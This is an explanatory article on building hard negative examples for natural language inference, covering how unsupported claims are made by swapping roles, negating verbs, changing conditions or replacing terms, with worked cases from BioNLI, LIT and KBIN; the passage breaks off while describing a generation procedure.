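# Generating hard negative examples for natural language inference by altering the structure of a supported claim

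## What natural language inference is and why good negative examples are scarce

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, supports a claim, the hypothesis. The reader takes the premise as given, and it can be anything from a sentence to a scientific abstract. Researchers also call the task recognizing textual entailment, after a series of competitions that began in 2005. Question answering, summarization and search all depend on it, since an answer or a summary is of little use unless some source supports it.

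Annotators usually give each pair of premise and hypothesis one of three labels. *AdvEntuRe* (Kang, Khot and colleagues, 2018) defines a pair as an entailment if the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is true, a contradiction if the hypothesis is false whenever the premise is true, and neutral if the truth of the premise leaves the hypothesis open. A negative example is either a contradiction or a neutral pair.

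Suppose the premise is "Drug A reduced the activity of enzyme B in liver cells at 10 mg and had no effect in kidney cells." The premise entails "Drug A inhibits enzyme B in liver cells" and contradicts "Drug A inhibits enzyme B in kidney cells". "Drug A inhibits enzyme B in heart cells" is neutral, because the premise covers only liver and kidney cells and the claim may well be true.

In practice, entailment is judged more loosely than the definitions suggest. For the 2008 competition described in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues asked only whether a person with ordinary knowledge of language and the world would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". One of their texts reports that four people died when a tornado hit a boy scout camp in Iowa. They labelled the hypothesis that the tornado killed four boy scouts "unknown",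 their word for neutral, presumably because some of the dead could have been adults. The drug example needs similar latitude, because its supported hypothesis changes "reduced the activity" to "inhibits" and omits the dose, and a strict reader could object to both changes.

### Why many datasets merge contradiction and neutral

The line between contradiction and neutral depends on whether we assume that two sentences describe the same event, which the sentences themselves rarely make clear. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific Ocean and a boat that sank in the Atlantic Ocean. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking and are neutral if they describe two. Neither assumption works for every pair. If annotators never assume a shared event, they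 will find contradictions only between broad universal statements, but if they always assume one, they must conclude that a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch.

Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem in the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs, by using photo captions as premises and asking for hypotheses about the same photo. This works within the corpus but can lead to errors on other text. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) paired claims with sentences from Wikipedia pages that were mostly about something else. Of their 1,143 pairs, 905 were neutral and 66 were contradictions. They trained a model on five standard NLI datasets, and it caught 92% of the true contradictions, but only about 16% of the pairs it labelled as contradictions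 really were. They had chosen only pairs that an earlier model had labelled as entailments or contradictions, so the error rate is probably lower in ordinary use.

Human annotators have trouble with the boundary too. In SNLI, agreement beyond chance (on a scale where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The clearest evidence for merging the labels comes from *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of claims that readers must check against several Wikipedia articles at once. One claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie by an American director, and the evidence is that the English director Christopher Nolan made a Batman film that year. "English" clashes with "American", but Bale could have made another film in 2010, so the evidence doesn't refute the claim. Jiang and colleagues wrote a long list of rules for such cases,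 but in a check of 100 claims, another annotator matched the majority label only 63% of the time. Merging "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported" raised the match rate to 90%.

There is also a practical reason to group the two kinds of failure together. Someone checking whether a source supports a chatbot's reply needs a yes or a no, so *Rome was built in 1776*, a 2021 paper on factual correctness in generated replies, labels both "factually inconsistent". The 2008 competition kept a two-way score alongside the new three-way one, and the biomedical dataset BioNLI has only the labels "entailed" and "not entailed".

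Merging the labels makes negative examples much easier to produce, because it is enough to show that the premise does not support the new claim. The kidney sentence and the heart sentence are therefore equally usable. However, the merged label no longer distinguishes a drug that failed in kidney cells from a drug that nobody tried in heart cells, a difference a doctor would want to know.

Merging does not help with the other boundary, between neutral and entailment. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people relabel each of 225 SNLI pairs originally labeled neutral. All five agreed on only 105 pairs, and the majority chose entailment for 31 of the 225. They deliberately included many pairs whose label changes when the photo replaces the caption, so neutral labels in general may be more stable than these results suggest. Even so, several sensible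 readers can judge a claim supported when its writer intended it to be unsupported.

### Easy and hard negatives

A sentence on another subject, such as "The city opened a new bridge in 1932", is a valid negative for the drug premise but a nearly useless one, because a program can reject it just by comparing topics. The kidney sentence is harder to reject. Seven of its eight words occur in the premise, as do seven of the eight words in the supported liver sentence, so a program that counts shared words gives both the same score. To tell them apart, a program has to work out which result belongs to which kind of cell.

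A negative is hard when it stays so close to a supported claim in wording and topic that a model can reject it only by comparing it with the premise. The difficulty need not come from specialist content. Kang and colleagues gave a model that was strong at the time the premise "The red box is in the blue box" and the hypothesis "The blue box is in the red box". The model predicted entailment with a score of 92.1%, although the hypothesis uses the same words to state the reverse relation.

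Mistakes of this kind are common in practice. *ScienceJudge* (2026), a paper on checking scientific sentences against their evidence, reports that unsupported sentences often keep most of a faithful claim and change one local relation. *When Verification Fails* (2026) uses "hard negatives" in the same sense, for claims deliberately corrupted until the source no longer supports them. Existing test sets contain few such cases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had a language model write out the reasoning needed for 24,000 examples from nine datasets. Most examples required little more than finding the relevant statement, and some datasets tested almost nothing except word matching. They also trained a small checker, and its errors on general topics came mainly from relying on overlap in wording.

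### Why hand-written negatives disappoint

The obvious way to get negative examples is to ask people to write them. For SNLI, about 2,500 crowd workers (people paid to do short online tasks) read photo captions and, for each one, wrote a sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used nearly the same instructions in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* to build MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten kinds of text, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports.

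Workers who have to write thousands of false sentences develop habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how much those habits reveal the correct label. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses without the premises. On a sound dataset, this classifier should do no better than guessing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time. It correctly labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI.

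An artifact is a pattern that predicts the label without the reasoning that the task is meant to test. Contradictions often used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". "Sleeping" was also common, since it rules out almost any activity in a photo, as was "cat", because so many of the photos show dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to add a motive or an adjective, and they were longer. Entailed ones replaced "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions caused some of these patterns. The example shown to workers described two dogs running through a field, and it gave "animals outdoors" as the true sentence and pets on a couch as the false one.

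The artifacts had inflated the best models' scores. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into the examples that a classifier got right without seeing the premise and those it got wrong. The strongest of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the first part and 72.7% on the second. The researchers also warn against simply deleting the easy examples. The individual examples are correct, but their distribution is biased, and removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a clue against contradiction.

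Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and by the largest relative margin where people had written the hypotheses. It also reached 87%, against a baseline of 65%, on a dataset built automatically by using templates to turn annotations about verbs into NLI pairs. It did no better than the baseline on another automatically built dataset, in which the premise was a sentence with a pronoun, such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis replaced the pronoun with the right or wrong noun. This result is weak evidence because the dataset had only about 3,400 pairs, which gave the classifier little to learn from. But it fits the idea that the label is harder to predict from the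 claim alone when a supported and an unsupported claim differ by one controlled change.

Warning writers against obvious negation words helps up to a point. For the dataset in *MEVER* (2026), annotators negated 300 claims from scientific papers while avoiding words like "not", and a model without the evidence then scored about 53%, close to chance. Jiang and colleagues took similar care with the much larger HoVer dataset, capping the share of negated claims that contained a negation word. They also used a language model to suggest word substitutions, after finding that people drew on a small, fixed vocabulary. A model without the evidence still got 63.7% right on a set where half the claims were supported.

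Having a language model write the hypotheses does not remove these habits either. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the original SNLI instructions. A classifier that received only the hypotheses scored 72% on the human-written ones and between 86% and 96% on the models' versions. For a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote a hypothesis about two women "swimming in a pool", a phrase it used more than 10,000 times. Those models are old now, but free-form prompts still produce recognizable patterns. *CaseFacts* (2026) had a language model write false legal principles, which came out long and full of "unless" clauses, and a second pass had to shorten them to match the true ones.

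Good negative examples are even scarcer in expert fields. SNLI premises average 14 words and anyone can read them, but writing a plausible false conclusion for a biochemistry abstract requires understanding the mechanism and the evidence for it. *BioNLI* (Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian, 2022) notes that negative examples are "seldom explicit in publications", since scientists publish the conclusions that their experiments support, not false alternatives labeled as such. Experts can write good negatives by hand, but their time is expensive. Contrast sets, for instance, group a test example with slightly edited versions that usually have a different label.

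### The procedure in outline

What abstracts do contain, in great numbers, is supported claims. The method is to start from one of those and damage it in a controlled way:

1. Choose a claim that the premise supports, such as "Drug A inhibits enzyme B in liver cells".
2. Edit its structure. Exchange the drug and the enzyme, turn "inhibits" into "activates", or move the claim from liver to kidney cells.
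3. Check the label. The kidney version is safe, because the premise reports no effect there. Replacing "in liver cells" with "at 10 mg" also changes a condition, yet the result is still true.
4. Measure the difficulty: find out whether a model can reject the new claim without the premise, or by topic alone.
5. Use the result to test a model or to train one.

People who build or test systems that check whether a text is supported by its source need such examples most. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a checker with 770 million parameters, small by current standards, trained on realistic factual errors that GPT-4 was prompted to generate. It matched GPT-4's accuracy, and the paper reports that its checkers cost a four-hundredth as much as GPT-4. Such checkers are already used for audits. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used a public classifier called HallOumi to check whether the cited pages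 supported 12,175 medical statements from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. In a comparison with human coders, the classifier disagreed on 19 statements, and on 16 of those the coders found support that it had missed. A checker therefore has to accept the liver sentence as reliably as it rejects the kidney one, which is a good reason to keep each edited claim together with its original.

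## Choosing a supported claim and editing it by rule

Supported claims are easy to find in biomedical abstracts, because many abstracts end with a sentence on what the experiments showed. To build BioNLI, Bastan and colleagues took abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. They used the concluding sentence as the hypothesis and the 3 to 15 sentences before it as the premise. This takes no expert time, since the scientists who ran the experiments have already written both parts.

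The abstracts come from *SuMe* (Bastan, Shankar and colleagues, 2022), an earlier dataset by the same group. The group started from 1.1 million papers and kept the abstracts that close with some form of the word "conclude". They then ran REACH, a program that extracts biochemical relations from text, and kept the cases where it found one protein or chemical regulating another. REACH also records which of the two is the regulator and whether the effect is positive or negative. Finally, a classifier picked out conclusions that explain a mechanism, meaning why or how one entity affects the other. It was trained on 886 sentences rated by biomedical graduate students and reached 74% on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. About 22,000 abstracts remained. On average the premise has 188 words and the conclusion 34.

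A true conclusion can still go beyond its premise. For SuMe, Bastan and colleagues had five biomedical experts check 125 examples. In 84% of them, the relation was correct and the conclusion described a mechanism. But for 15%, the experts said a reader needed background knowledge to get from the supporting sentences to the conclusion. That is acceptable in SuMe, a summarization dataset, but in an inference dataset it means that some pairs labelled "entailed" are really neutral. In the BioNLI paper, Bastan and colleagues argue that the conclusions are likely to be accurate because experts wrote them and other scientists reviewed them. This is better evidence that the conclusions are true than that the abstract alone supports them. If the same share holds for BioNLI, about 2,000 of its 13,489 positive examples depend on outside knowledge.

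The source of true claims depends on the kind of text. *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking* (Wright, Wadden and colleagues, 2022) used citation sentences, in which one paper reports a finding from another, and took the cited paper's abstract as the premise. These sentences often contain several findings, so a program has to split them first. A method that builds one claim per named entity produced 893 claims from 100 sentences, and reviewers accepted 111 as readable, self-contained, limited to one point and faithful to the source. A language model trained on human rewrites produced 156 claims, of which reviewers accepted 69. For news, *AMRFact* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) took 143,942 sentences from human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

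Any sentence supports itself, so an editor can skip the search for a supported claim by using one sentence as the premise and an altered copy as the hypothesis. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) does this with sentences from MultiNLI, for example pairing the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The method works on any text, but because the premise is a single sentence, a model never has to find the relevant evidence in a longer passage.

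### What an editor can take hold of

A program has to locate two roles before it can exchange them. BioNLI uses the simplest arrangement, with one pair of tags around the regulator and another around the regulated entity. The program leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The tags are easy to produce, but they include REACH's mistakes. In SuMe, experts judged the entities and the relation correct in 90% of the examples they checked.

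A dependency parse identifies the main verb with its subject and object. Semantic role labelling also identifies the verb's agent and target, wherever they appear in the sentence. "The drug inhibits the enzyme" and "The enzyme is inhibited by the drug" have different subjects but the same agent. An editor with this information can work on any sentence that has an agent and a target, without a field-specific tool like REACH.

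Some editing methods convert a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, change that representation, and generate a new sentence from it. Qiu and colleagues used Abstract Meaning Representation, which represents a sentence as a graph. The nodes are people, things and actions, and the links between them carry labels such as agent, target, time and location. Most structural edits then become small operations on the graph. A role swap exchanges the agent and target labels. A direction reversal replaces an action with its antonym from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts. A condition change replaces a time or place with another from the same article. Some edits that are awkward on plain text are also easy on the graph. For example, one news summary said that President Trump was considering firing the special counsel Robert Mueller, and deleting the "consider" node produced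 a sentence saying that Trump would fire Mueller. Qiu and colleagues could also reverse cause and effect, or turn "after" into "before". They generated 141,570 negatives this way and then filtered them, because some of the edits had not changed the meaning.

A knowledge base such as a medical vocabulary can link the word "aspirin" to an entry that lists its other names, its type and its closest relatives. An editor can use the entry to find believable replacements for aspirin, but not to work out what the word does in the sentence.

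### BioNLI's seven rules

The BioNLI paper illustrates its rules with a study of abscisic acid (ABA), a plant hormone. When researchers gave ABA to barley cells, the pH inside the cells rose from 7.11 to 7.30 within 45 minutes, before the cells began to express the gene RAB-16. Blocking the rise strongly reduced the gene's expression, but raising the pH artificially without the hormone did not switch the gene on. The researchers concluded that the ABA-induced pH increase accompanies the gene's expression, precedes it and is an essential part of the pathway, but is not sufficient to cause it.

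| Rule | What changes | Edited phrase | Negatives in BioNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap entity names | The two names trade places and the role tags stay put | "pH-induced ABA(i) increase" | 7,064 |
| Swap entity positions | The two names trade places and take their tags along | "pH-induced ABA(i) increase" | 7,022 |
| Replace an entity from the text | One of the two becomes another entity of the same type from the premise | none given | 116 |
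| Replace an entity from outside | One of the two becomes an entity of the same type that the premise never mentions | "integrin-induced pH(i) increase" | 5,574 |
| Negate a verb | A randomly chosen predicate changes polarity | "is not correlated with" | 3,042 |
| Change a number | A number becomes another number from the premise | none given | 1,472 |
| Replace an interaction word | A word such as "inhibition" becomes its antonym | "pH(i) decrease" | 1,674 |

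The two swaps produce sentences that differ only in their tags, and this should hold for any conclusion that mentions each entity once. In the ABA example, the original tags are also reversed. They mark pH as the regulator, although the hormone causes the pH to rise. Swapping the names while leaving the tags in place therefore corrects the tags but makes the sentence false. The swap also damages the notation, because the "(i)" after pH, which means "intracellular", stays in place and ends up attached to the hormone.

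Replacing an entity with another from the same abstract seems the best way to get a hard negative, since the new name belongs to the same experiment, but it is also the riskiest, because some or all of the edited claim may still be true. The ABA abstract mentions methylamine, a weak base that raises the pH inside the cells. Replacing ABA with methylamine would give a "methylamine-induced pH increase", which did happen. The full sentence would still be unsupported, but only because it also links that increase to the gene. BioNLI has just 116 negatives of this type, and Bastan and colleagues don't explain why there are so few.

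Swapping in an entity from outside the abstract is much safer. If the abstract never mentions integrin, a cell-surface protein, it cannot support a claim about integrin. But a model can reject such a claim just by checking whether the name occurs in the abstract.

How well verb negation works depends on which verb the program picks. Here it picked "is correlated with", which produced the clumsy claim that the pH increase "is not correlated with and even precedes" the gene's expression. Negating the last clause would have been much better, because it would turn "not sufficient to cause such expression" into a claim that the pH increase is sufficient, which the researchers tested and ruled out.

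The number rule applies only when both the conclusion and the premise contain a number, so it can't be used on the ABA conclusion, whose only digits are part of the gene's name. The antonym rule uses a list of interaction words that Bastan and colleagues collected. It gives the clearest result in the example, because a "decrease" in pH contradicts the measured rise from 7.11 to 7.30.

The conclusions are long, which helps all seven rules. A single edit is enough to make a sentence with four claims unsupported, because only one of the claims has to fail. Earlier work on checking summaries, notably FactCC (2019), already used most of the rules.

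The seven rules account for 25,964 negatives. Another 1,006 come from two methods in which a language model writes a new sentence, for a total of 26,970. The text of the paper gives 26,907, probably because two digits were transposed. More than half of all the negatives are role swaps, because swaps are the only edits that work on every tagged conclusion. In the development set, 5.7% of the conclusions allow only the two swaps, about 35% allow three edits, and about 39% allow four. To offset the imbalance between rules, Bastan and colleagues also released a version that caps each rule at 500 training examples.

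BioNLI applies every possible edit to the development and test abstracts, but only one to each abstract used for a training negative. The published counts imply that the training positives and negatives come from different abstracts. If so, BioNLI never trains a model on both a true conclusion and its edited version, although that comparison is the main advantage of making negatives by editing.

Experts checked only the BioNLI negatives written by a language model. The labels on the 96% generated by rules therefore depend entirely on the logic of those rules.

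### Which label each edit produces

That logic is weakest for the role swap. The result depends on the relation. If protein A binds protein B, then B also binds A, so the relation is symmetric and the swap changes nothing. Other relations can hold in only one direction. If Lois Lane's name came from Lola Lane's, then Lola's can't have come from Lois's, and the swap produces a contradiction. Most verbs belong to neither group. "The lawyer saw the actor" leaves open whether the actor saw the lawyer. Writing R(a, b) for "a stands in relation R to b", there are three possibilities:

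- if R(a, b) implies R(b, a), the swapped claim is still entailed;
- if R(a, b) implies that R(b, a) is false, it is a contradiction;
- if R(a, b) implies neither, it is neutral.

Researchers have given different labels to claims made by swapping the two participants. Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, labelled their swaps contradictions. Min and colleagues labelled theirs neutral and accepted some errors, noting that if the buyer met the seller, then the seller probably met the buyer. HANS, a test set that McCoy and colleagues built from sentence templates in 2019, has only the labels "entailment" and "non-entailment", so there is no need to choose between neutral and contradiction. Bastan and colleagues, who built BioNLI, write that a swap contradicts the original evidence, but add in a footnote that the relations in their data are directed and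 "not necessarily asymmetric". Biology has many feedback loops in which two molecules activate each other. BioNLI has only two labels, so the difference between neutral and contradiction doesn't matter there, but a swapped claim about a feedback loop could be true.

The results below come from applying the edits to the claim "Drug A inhibits enzyme B in liver cells". The premise is again that the drug reduced the enzyme's activity in liver cells at 10 mg and had no effect in kidney cells.

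| Edit | New claim | Label | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the roles | Enzyme B inhibits drug A in liver cells | Neutral | The relation is not symmetric, and the premise does not also report the reverse effect |
| Swap the roles and make the verb passive | Enzyme B is inhibited by drug A in liver cells | Entailment | None: the two changes cancel out, so this is never a negative |
| Reverse the direction | Drug A activates enzyme B in liver cells | Contradiction | The two verbs exclude each other under the same conditions |
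| Negate the relation | Drug A does not inhibit enzyme B in liver cells | Contradiction | The negation falls on the relation that the premise reports |
| Move to a condition with the opposite result | Drug A inhibits enzyme B in kidney cells | Contradiction | The premise reports a conflicting result for the new condition |
| Move to an unmentioned condition | Drug A inhibits enzyme B in heart cells | Neutral | No general statement in the premise covers the new condition |
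| Narrow the claim | Drug A inhibits enzyme B in liver cells at 10 mg | Entailment | It becomes a negative only if the premise does not cover the added condition |
| Widen the claim | Drug A inhibits enzyme B in all cells | Contradiction | The premise reports an exception; without one, the label is neutral |
| Replace an entity | Drug C inhibits enzyme B in liver cells | Neutral | The new name is not a synonym or a broader term for the old one |

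The swapped claim in the first row is neutral because the premise covers only the drug's effect on the enzyme. The enzyme might well act on the drug too, since many enzymes break drugs down.

Symmetric relations can be hard to exclude. *Inferring symmetry in natural language* (2020) distinguishes symmetric verbs from reciprocal ones. "John and Mary hug" describes one event that involves both people, while "John and Mary hug each other" can describe two events, one after the other with the roles reversed. Swapping the names is guaranteed to keep the claim true only in the symmetric case. People don't reliably separate the two cases when they see only sentences, and experimenters have had to use pictures, so an editor is better off excluding both.

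*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) applies such a precondition when editing descriptions of photos, with the photo as the premise. The editing instructions allow a swap only if the relation is asymmetric, and a filter blocks swaps around "next to", "near" and "with". An automatic check of 500 edited relations, which included changed verbs as well as swaps, still flagged 114 as accidentally true. That figure is rough, because the checking model's judgments matched those of human judges on only 56% of relation cases. A likely cause of such errors is that the program had only the caption to work from, and a photo usually shows much more than its caption mentions.

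Two edits can also undo each other. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes this for converses, pairs of words like "buy" and "sell" that describe one event from opposite sides. If "John bought the car from Sam" is true, changing it to "John sold the car to Sam" makes it false, but swapping John and Sam as well makes it true again. This doesn't work with antonyms, since "Enzyme B activates drug A" is not a paraphrase of "Drug A inhibits enzyme B". A program that combines edits therefore has to distinguish converses from antonyms.

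Replacing a word with its antonym can leave a claim supported, as it did in an example from Qiu and colleagues. The article in their example reports that the tennis player Martina Hingis received a two-year suspension in 2007 after testing positive for cocaine at Wimbledon, and the summary says that she has ended a two-year ban. To illustrate a direction reversal, they changed the summary to "Hingis began a two-year ban after testing positive for cocaine". The article supports this sentence too, because she had to begin the ban before she could end it.

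Negation may not produce a contradiction when the two claims differ in how specific they are. "I have a sibling" does not contradict "I do not have a sister", since the sibling may be a brother. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018), a dataset of sentence pairs about speakers and their lives, has rules for such cases. It also treats changing "like" to "dislike" as a contradiction and changing "have a pet" to "have a sibling" as neutral, because a person can have both.

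Changes of condition need the most care because narrowing a claim often leaves it true, as adding "at 10 mg" does. Adding "at 5 mg" would make it neutral. General claims stay true when narrowed. For example, if a drug works in all cells, it works in liver cells. Claims that something exists or happens somewhere stay true when widened, so if the drug works in some liver cells, it works in some cells. A program that replaces one tissue with another therefore has to check which tissues the premise covers. If the premise had said that the drug worked in every tissue tested, including kidney, changing "liver" to "kidney" would have produced another true claim, wrongly labeled "not entailed".

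### Editing through a grammar

The stray "(i)" in the ABA example shows how easily a string edit damages a sentence. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by editing the sentence's meaning and leaving the wording to a grammar. It uses the English Resource Grammar, which linguists have written by hand over more than twenty years and which can both analyse and generate sentences. For "Alice saw Bob", the grammar produces a list of elements: someone named Alice, someone named Bob, and a past event of seeing that links them. To get "It is Alice who saw Bob", a rule adds an element for "it is", connects it to Alice and to the event, and makes it the main element of the sentence. The grammar then generates sentences that express this meaning, and the language model GPT-2 picks the most natural one. The grammar can't generate an ungrammatical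 sentence such as "Alice may will see Bob".

LIT has rules for seven changes, which it can also combine: questions, "it is ... who" sentences, tense, the word "may", negation, the passive, and swaps of subject and object. Three graduate students judged 50 sentences for each of eleven single or combined changes. A majority accepted every sentence that had only gained a "may" or moved to the present or future tense, but only 82% of those that were both past and passive. The students did not rate swaps or negations, and a grammar does not prevent silly ones. LIT's examples of swaps include "The mountain looks at the people" and "It is a board game that is playing a woman".

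For their tests on natural language inference, Li and colleagues used only changes that they expected to affect the label predictably. Putting a sentence in the passive or the "it is ... who" form keeps the original label. Adding "may" to the premise makes the pair neutral, because saying that something may be happening neither supports nor excludes the hypothesis. Putting one sentence in the past and the other in the future also makes the pair neutral, though Li and colleagues note that this rule can fail, since "Alice died" contradicts "Alice will be eating". Three experts checked 100 pairs and agreed with the predicted label for 92% of the pairs where it was predicted to stay the same and 76% of those where it was predicted to change.

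The results show that when a rule always produces the same label, a model may learn to associate the edit with that label. RoBERTa-large, a strong model at the time, was trained on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. It got 91% of a set of original pairs right, but only 15% after "may" was added to the premises. Once Li and colleagues added edited pairs to its training, it scored 99% on the "may" pairs. Experts agreed with the labels less often than that, so the model had apparently learned the labelling rule, including its mistakes. Li and colleagues concede that it may have memorized that "may" means neutral, which would make the edit an artifact. LIT's grammar also limits its coverage, since it successfully transformed only about 20% of the pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI.

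### Passives and reversed roles

The remedy is to use the same surface change with more than one label, as the 2018 study by Kim and colleagues did from the start. They first turned SNLI hypotheses into the passive, which keeps the label. Training on these alone could have taught a model to ignore word order, so whenever the original pair was an entailment, they also made a version with the roles reversed and labelled it a contradiction. "A woman is using a large umbrella" became "A large umbrella is being used by a woman" (entailment) and "A woman is being used by a large umbrella" (contradiction). A semantic role labeller found the agent and the target, and a parser helped to choose the right verb form. To avoid reversals that stay true, they left out reciprocal verbs such as "meet" and "kiss", and verbs used with the preposition "with". This produced 129,832 passives and 39,482 reversals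 for training.

Three existing models labelled between 81% and 84% of the passives correctly, but at most 5% of the reversals. After training on the new examples, two of the three labelled at least 98% of the reversals correctly.

These scores are weak evidence about grammar, though, because a classifier that never saw the premise identified 96% of the reversals. People wear hats, so a sentence in which a hat wears a man is false whatever the photo shows. Verbs that link a person to an object, such as "wear" and "use," are therefore poor choices for role swaps meant to produce hard negatives.

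Kim and colleagues then looked for roles that are equally believable in either order, and chose people's names. SNLI has few names, so they turned to FEVER, a dataset of claims for checking against Wikipedia. The Lois Lane example is one of theirs. A classifier that saw only the claim got 16% of these reversals right, which they took as a sign that the reversed claims were more plausible. Part of the drop is probably because 92% of the pairs in their version of FEVER were neutral, which encourages a classifier to answer "neutral" whatever the claim. The models did have more trouble with the name reversals. The two that had mastered the passives reached 62% and 75% after training, and the third, which ignores word order by design, got 14%.

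Plausible swaps were also scarce. The claim had to be an entailment with one person as the agent and another as the target of a non-reciprocal verb. Kim and colleagues found 3,154 such claims for training but only 69 for testing, so the percentages above are imprecise.

Their last type of example avoids the scarcity by editing the premise as well. A program inserts invented dates of birth and death after a person's name and writes a claim about one of them. One premise states that the actress Emilia Clarke was born on April 25, 860 and died on November 9, 920, and the claim that she died in April is a contradiction. Half of the contradictions swap the dates of birth and death. Because the program writes the evidence, it can label each claim and make all three labels equally common. None of the models did better than guessing on these examples at first. After training on 143,053 of them, the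 two that use word order scored 97% and 99%.

### Replacing a term with a close relative

Swaps and reversals rearrange what a claim already contains. An editor who brings in a new term has to choose one that is wrong but believable, and in medicine a random choice is usually neither fluent nor tempting. Wright and colleagues developed a method called KBIN (knowledge base informed negations) that relies on the Unified Medical Language System, a vocabulary that merges hundreds of medical terminologies and arranges their concepts in a hierarchy. It has five steps:

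1. Find the medical terms in the claim and link each one to its entry in the vocabulary.
2. Collect the entry's siblings, meaning the concepts that share a parent with it in the hierarchy, and keep those of the same type, such as "clinical drug".
3. Rank them by similarity to the original, using numerical representations of concepts learned from medical documents, and keep the 20 closest.
4. Put each of the 20 into the claim under its official name and its other names, and let GPT-2 choose the most fluent version for each concept.
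5. From the resulting sentences, pick the one that an NLI model rates as the strongest contradiction of the original claim.

The vocabulary includes some verb phrases, so KBIN can also change relations. It turned a claim that a signal "prevents" constitutive stimulation into one that the signal "accelerates" it. Another edit was ungrammatical, replacing "kills viable cells" with "mediate viable cells" in a claim about the activation of a gene.

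Wright and colleagues compared KBIN with two simpler methods on 100 claims each. One replaces an entity with a random one of the same type. The other, from earlier work by Saakyan and colleagues, removes a keyword and uses a language model to fill in the blank. Annotators skipped sentences they couldn't understand and compared the rest with the original claims.

| Method | Understandable | Definitely false | Might be true | Still true |
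|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random entity of the same type | 83 | 1 | 81 | 1 |
| Language model fills a blank | 83 | 10 | 64 | 9 |
| KBIN | 93 | 15 | 75 | 3 |

KBIN produced the most readable sentences and the most contradictions. Although its last step selects for contradiction, only 15 of its 93 understandable sentences were definitely false. The random replacements were almost all neutral, as the table of edits above would suggest, since a finding about one drug seldom tells us anything about a related one. Wright and colleagues labelled KBIN's output "refuted" when they trained a fact checker on it. By the annotators' ratings, that label was right for only the 15 false sentences, while "not supported" would have been right for 90 of the 93.

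## Generating a new false sentence under constraints

An edit usually leaves traces that a classifier can learn. The edited sentence is often clumsy because its author wrote the rest of it around the word that the program replaced. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate the coherence of summaries altered by FactCC's rules, and the average was 2.24 out of 5. Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (*Falsesum*, 2022) trained a classifier on FactCC's claims without the articles, and it still told true claims from false ones 82% of the time, against 51% for always guessing the more common label. In BioNLI, the entity tagged as the regulator tends to be the subject of a true conclusion, so a model can detect most swapped sentences from the tags alone.

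Small edits can also fail to change the label. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) describes a favourable game review that begins "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast to play it" and ends with the reviewer eager to buy the game. An automatic editor meant to make the review negative only changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", so the review stayed positive.

A language model can instead write the whole sentence from scratch, so that its grammar and word choice fit the false content. Howard and colleagues accept a sentence that differs more from the original to get more natural wording. For inference data, making sure that the new sentence is false is the harder problem.

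### Keeping the mistakes of a trained writer

BioNLI's simplest neural method, GEN, relies on a model's own errors. The SuMe dataset trains models to read an abstract without its conclusion, say whether the relation between two given entities is positive or negative, and then write the concluding sentence. The best model in the SuMe paper was SciFive, a language model adapted to scientific text, after extra training on 611,000 abstracts with ordinary conclusions. Bastan and colleagues asked three biomedical experts to judge 100 of its outputs. The abstract supported 53 of them, and only 32 were acceptable on every count. This is a poor result for a summarizer, but it means nearly half the outputs were fluent claims that the abstract did not support.

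For BioNLI, Bastan and colleagues collected such errors in three steps:

1. Divide the abstracts into five parts, or folds.
2. Train the model on four folds and have it write conclusions for the fifth, then repeat until every fold has had its turn. The model therefore never writes about an abstract whose real conclusion it saw in training and could repeat from memory.
3. Keep an output as a negative only if it differs enough from the real conclusion and names the wrong relation between the two entities. The measure of difference is BLEURT, a program that scores how close two sentences are in meaning, and the score must be below 0.45.

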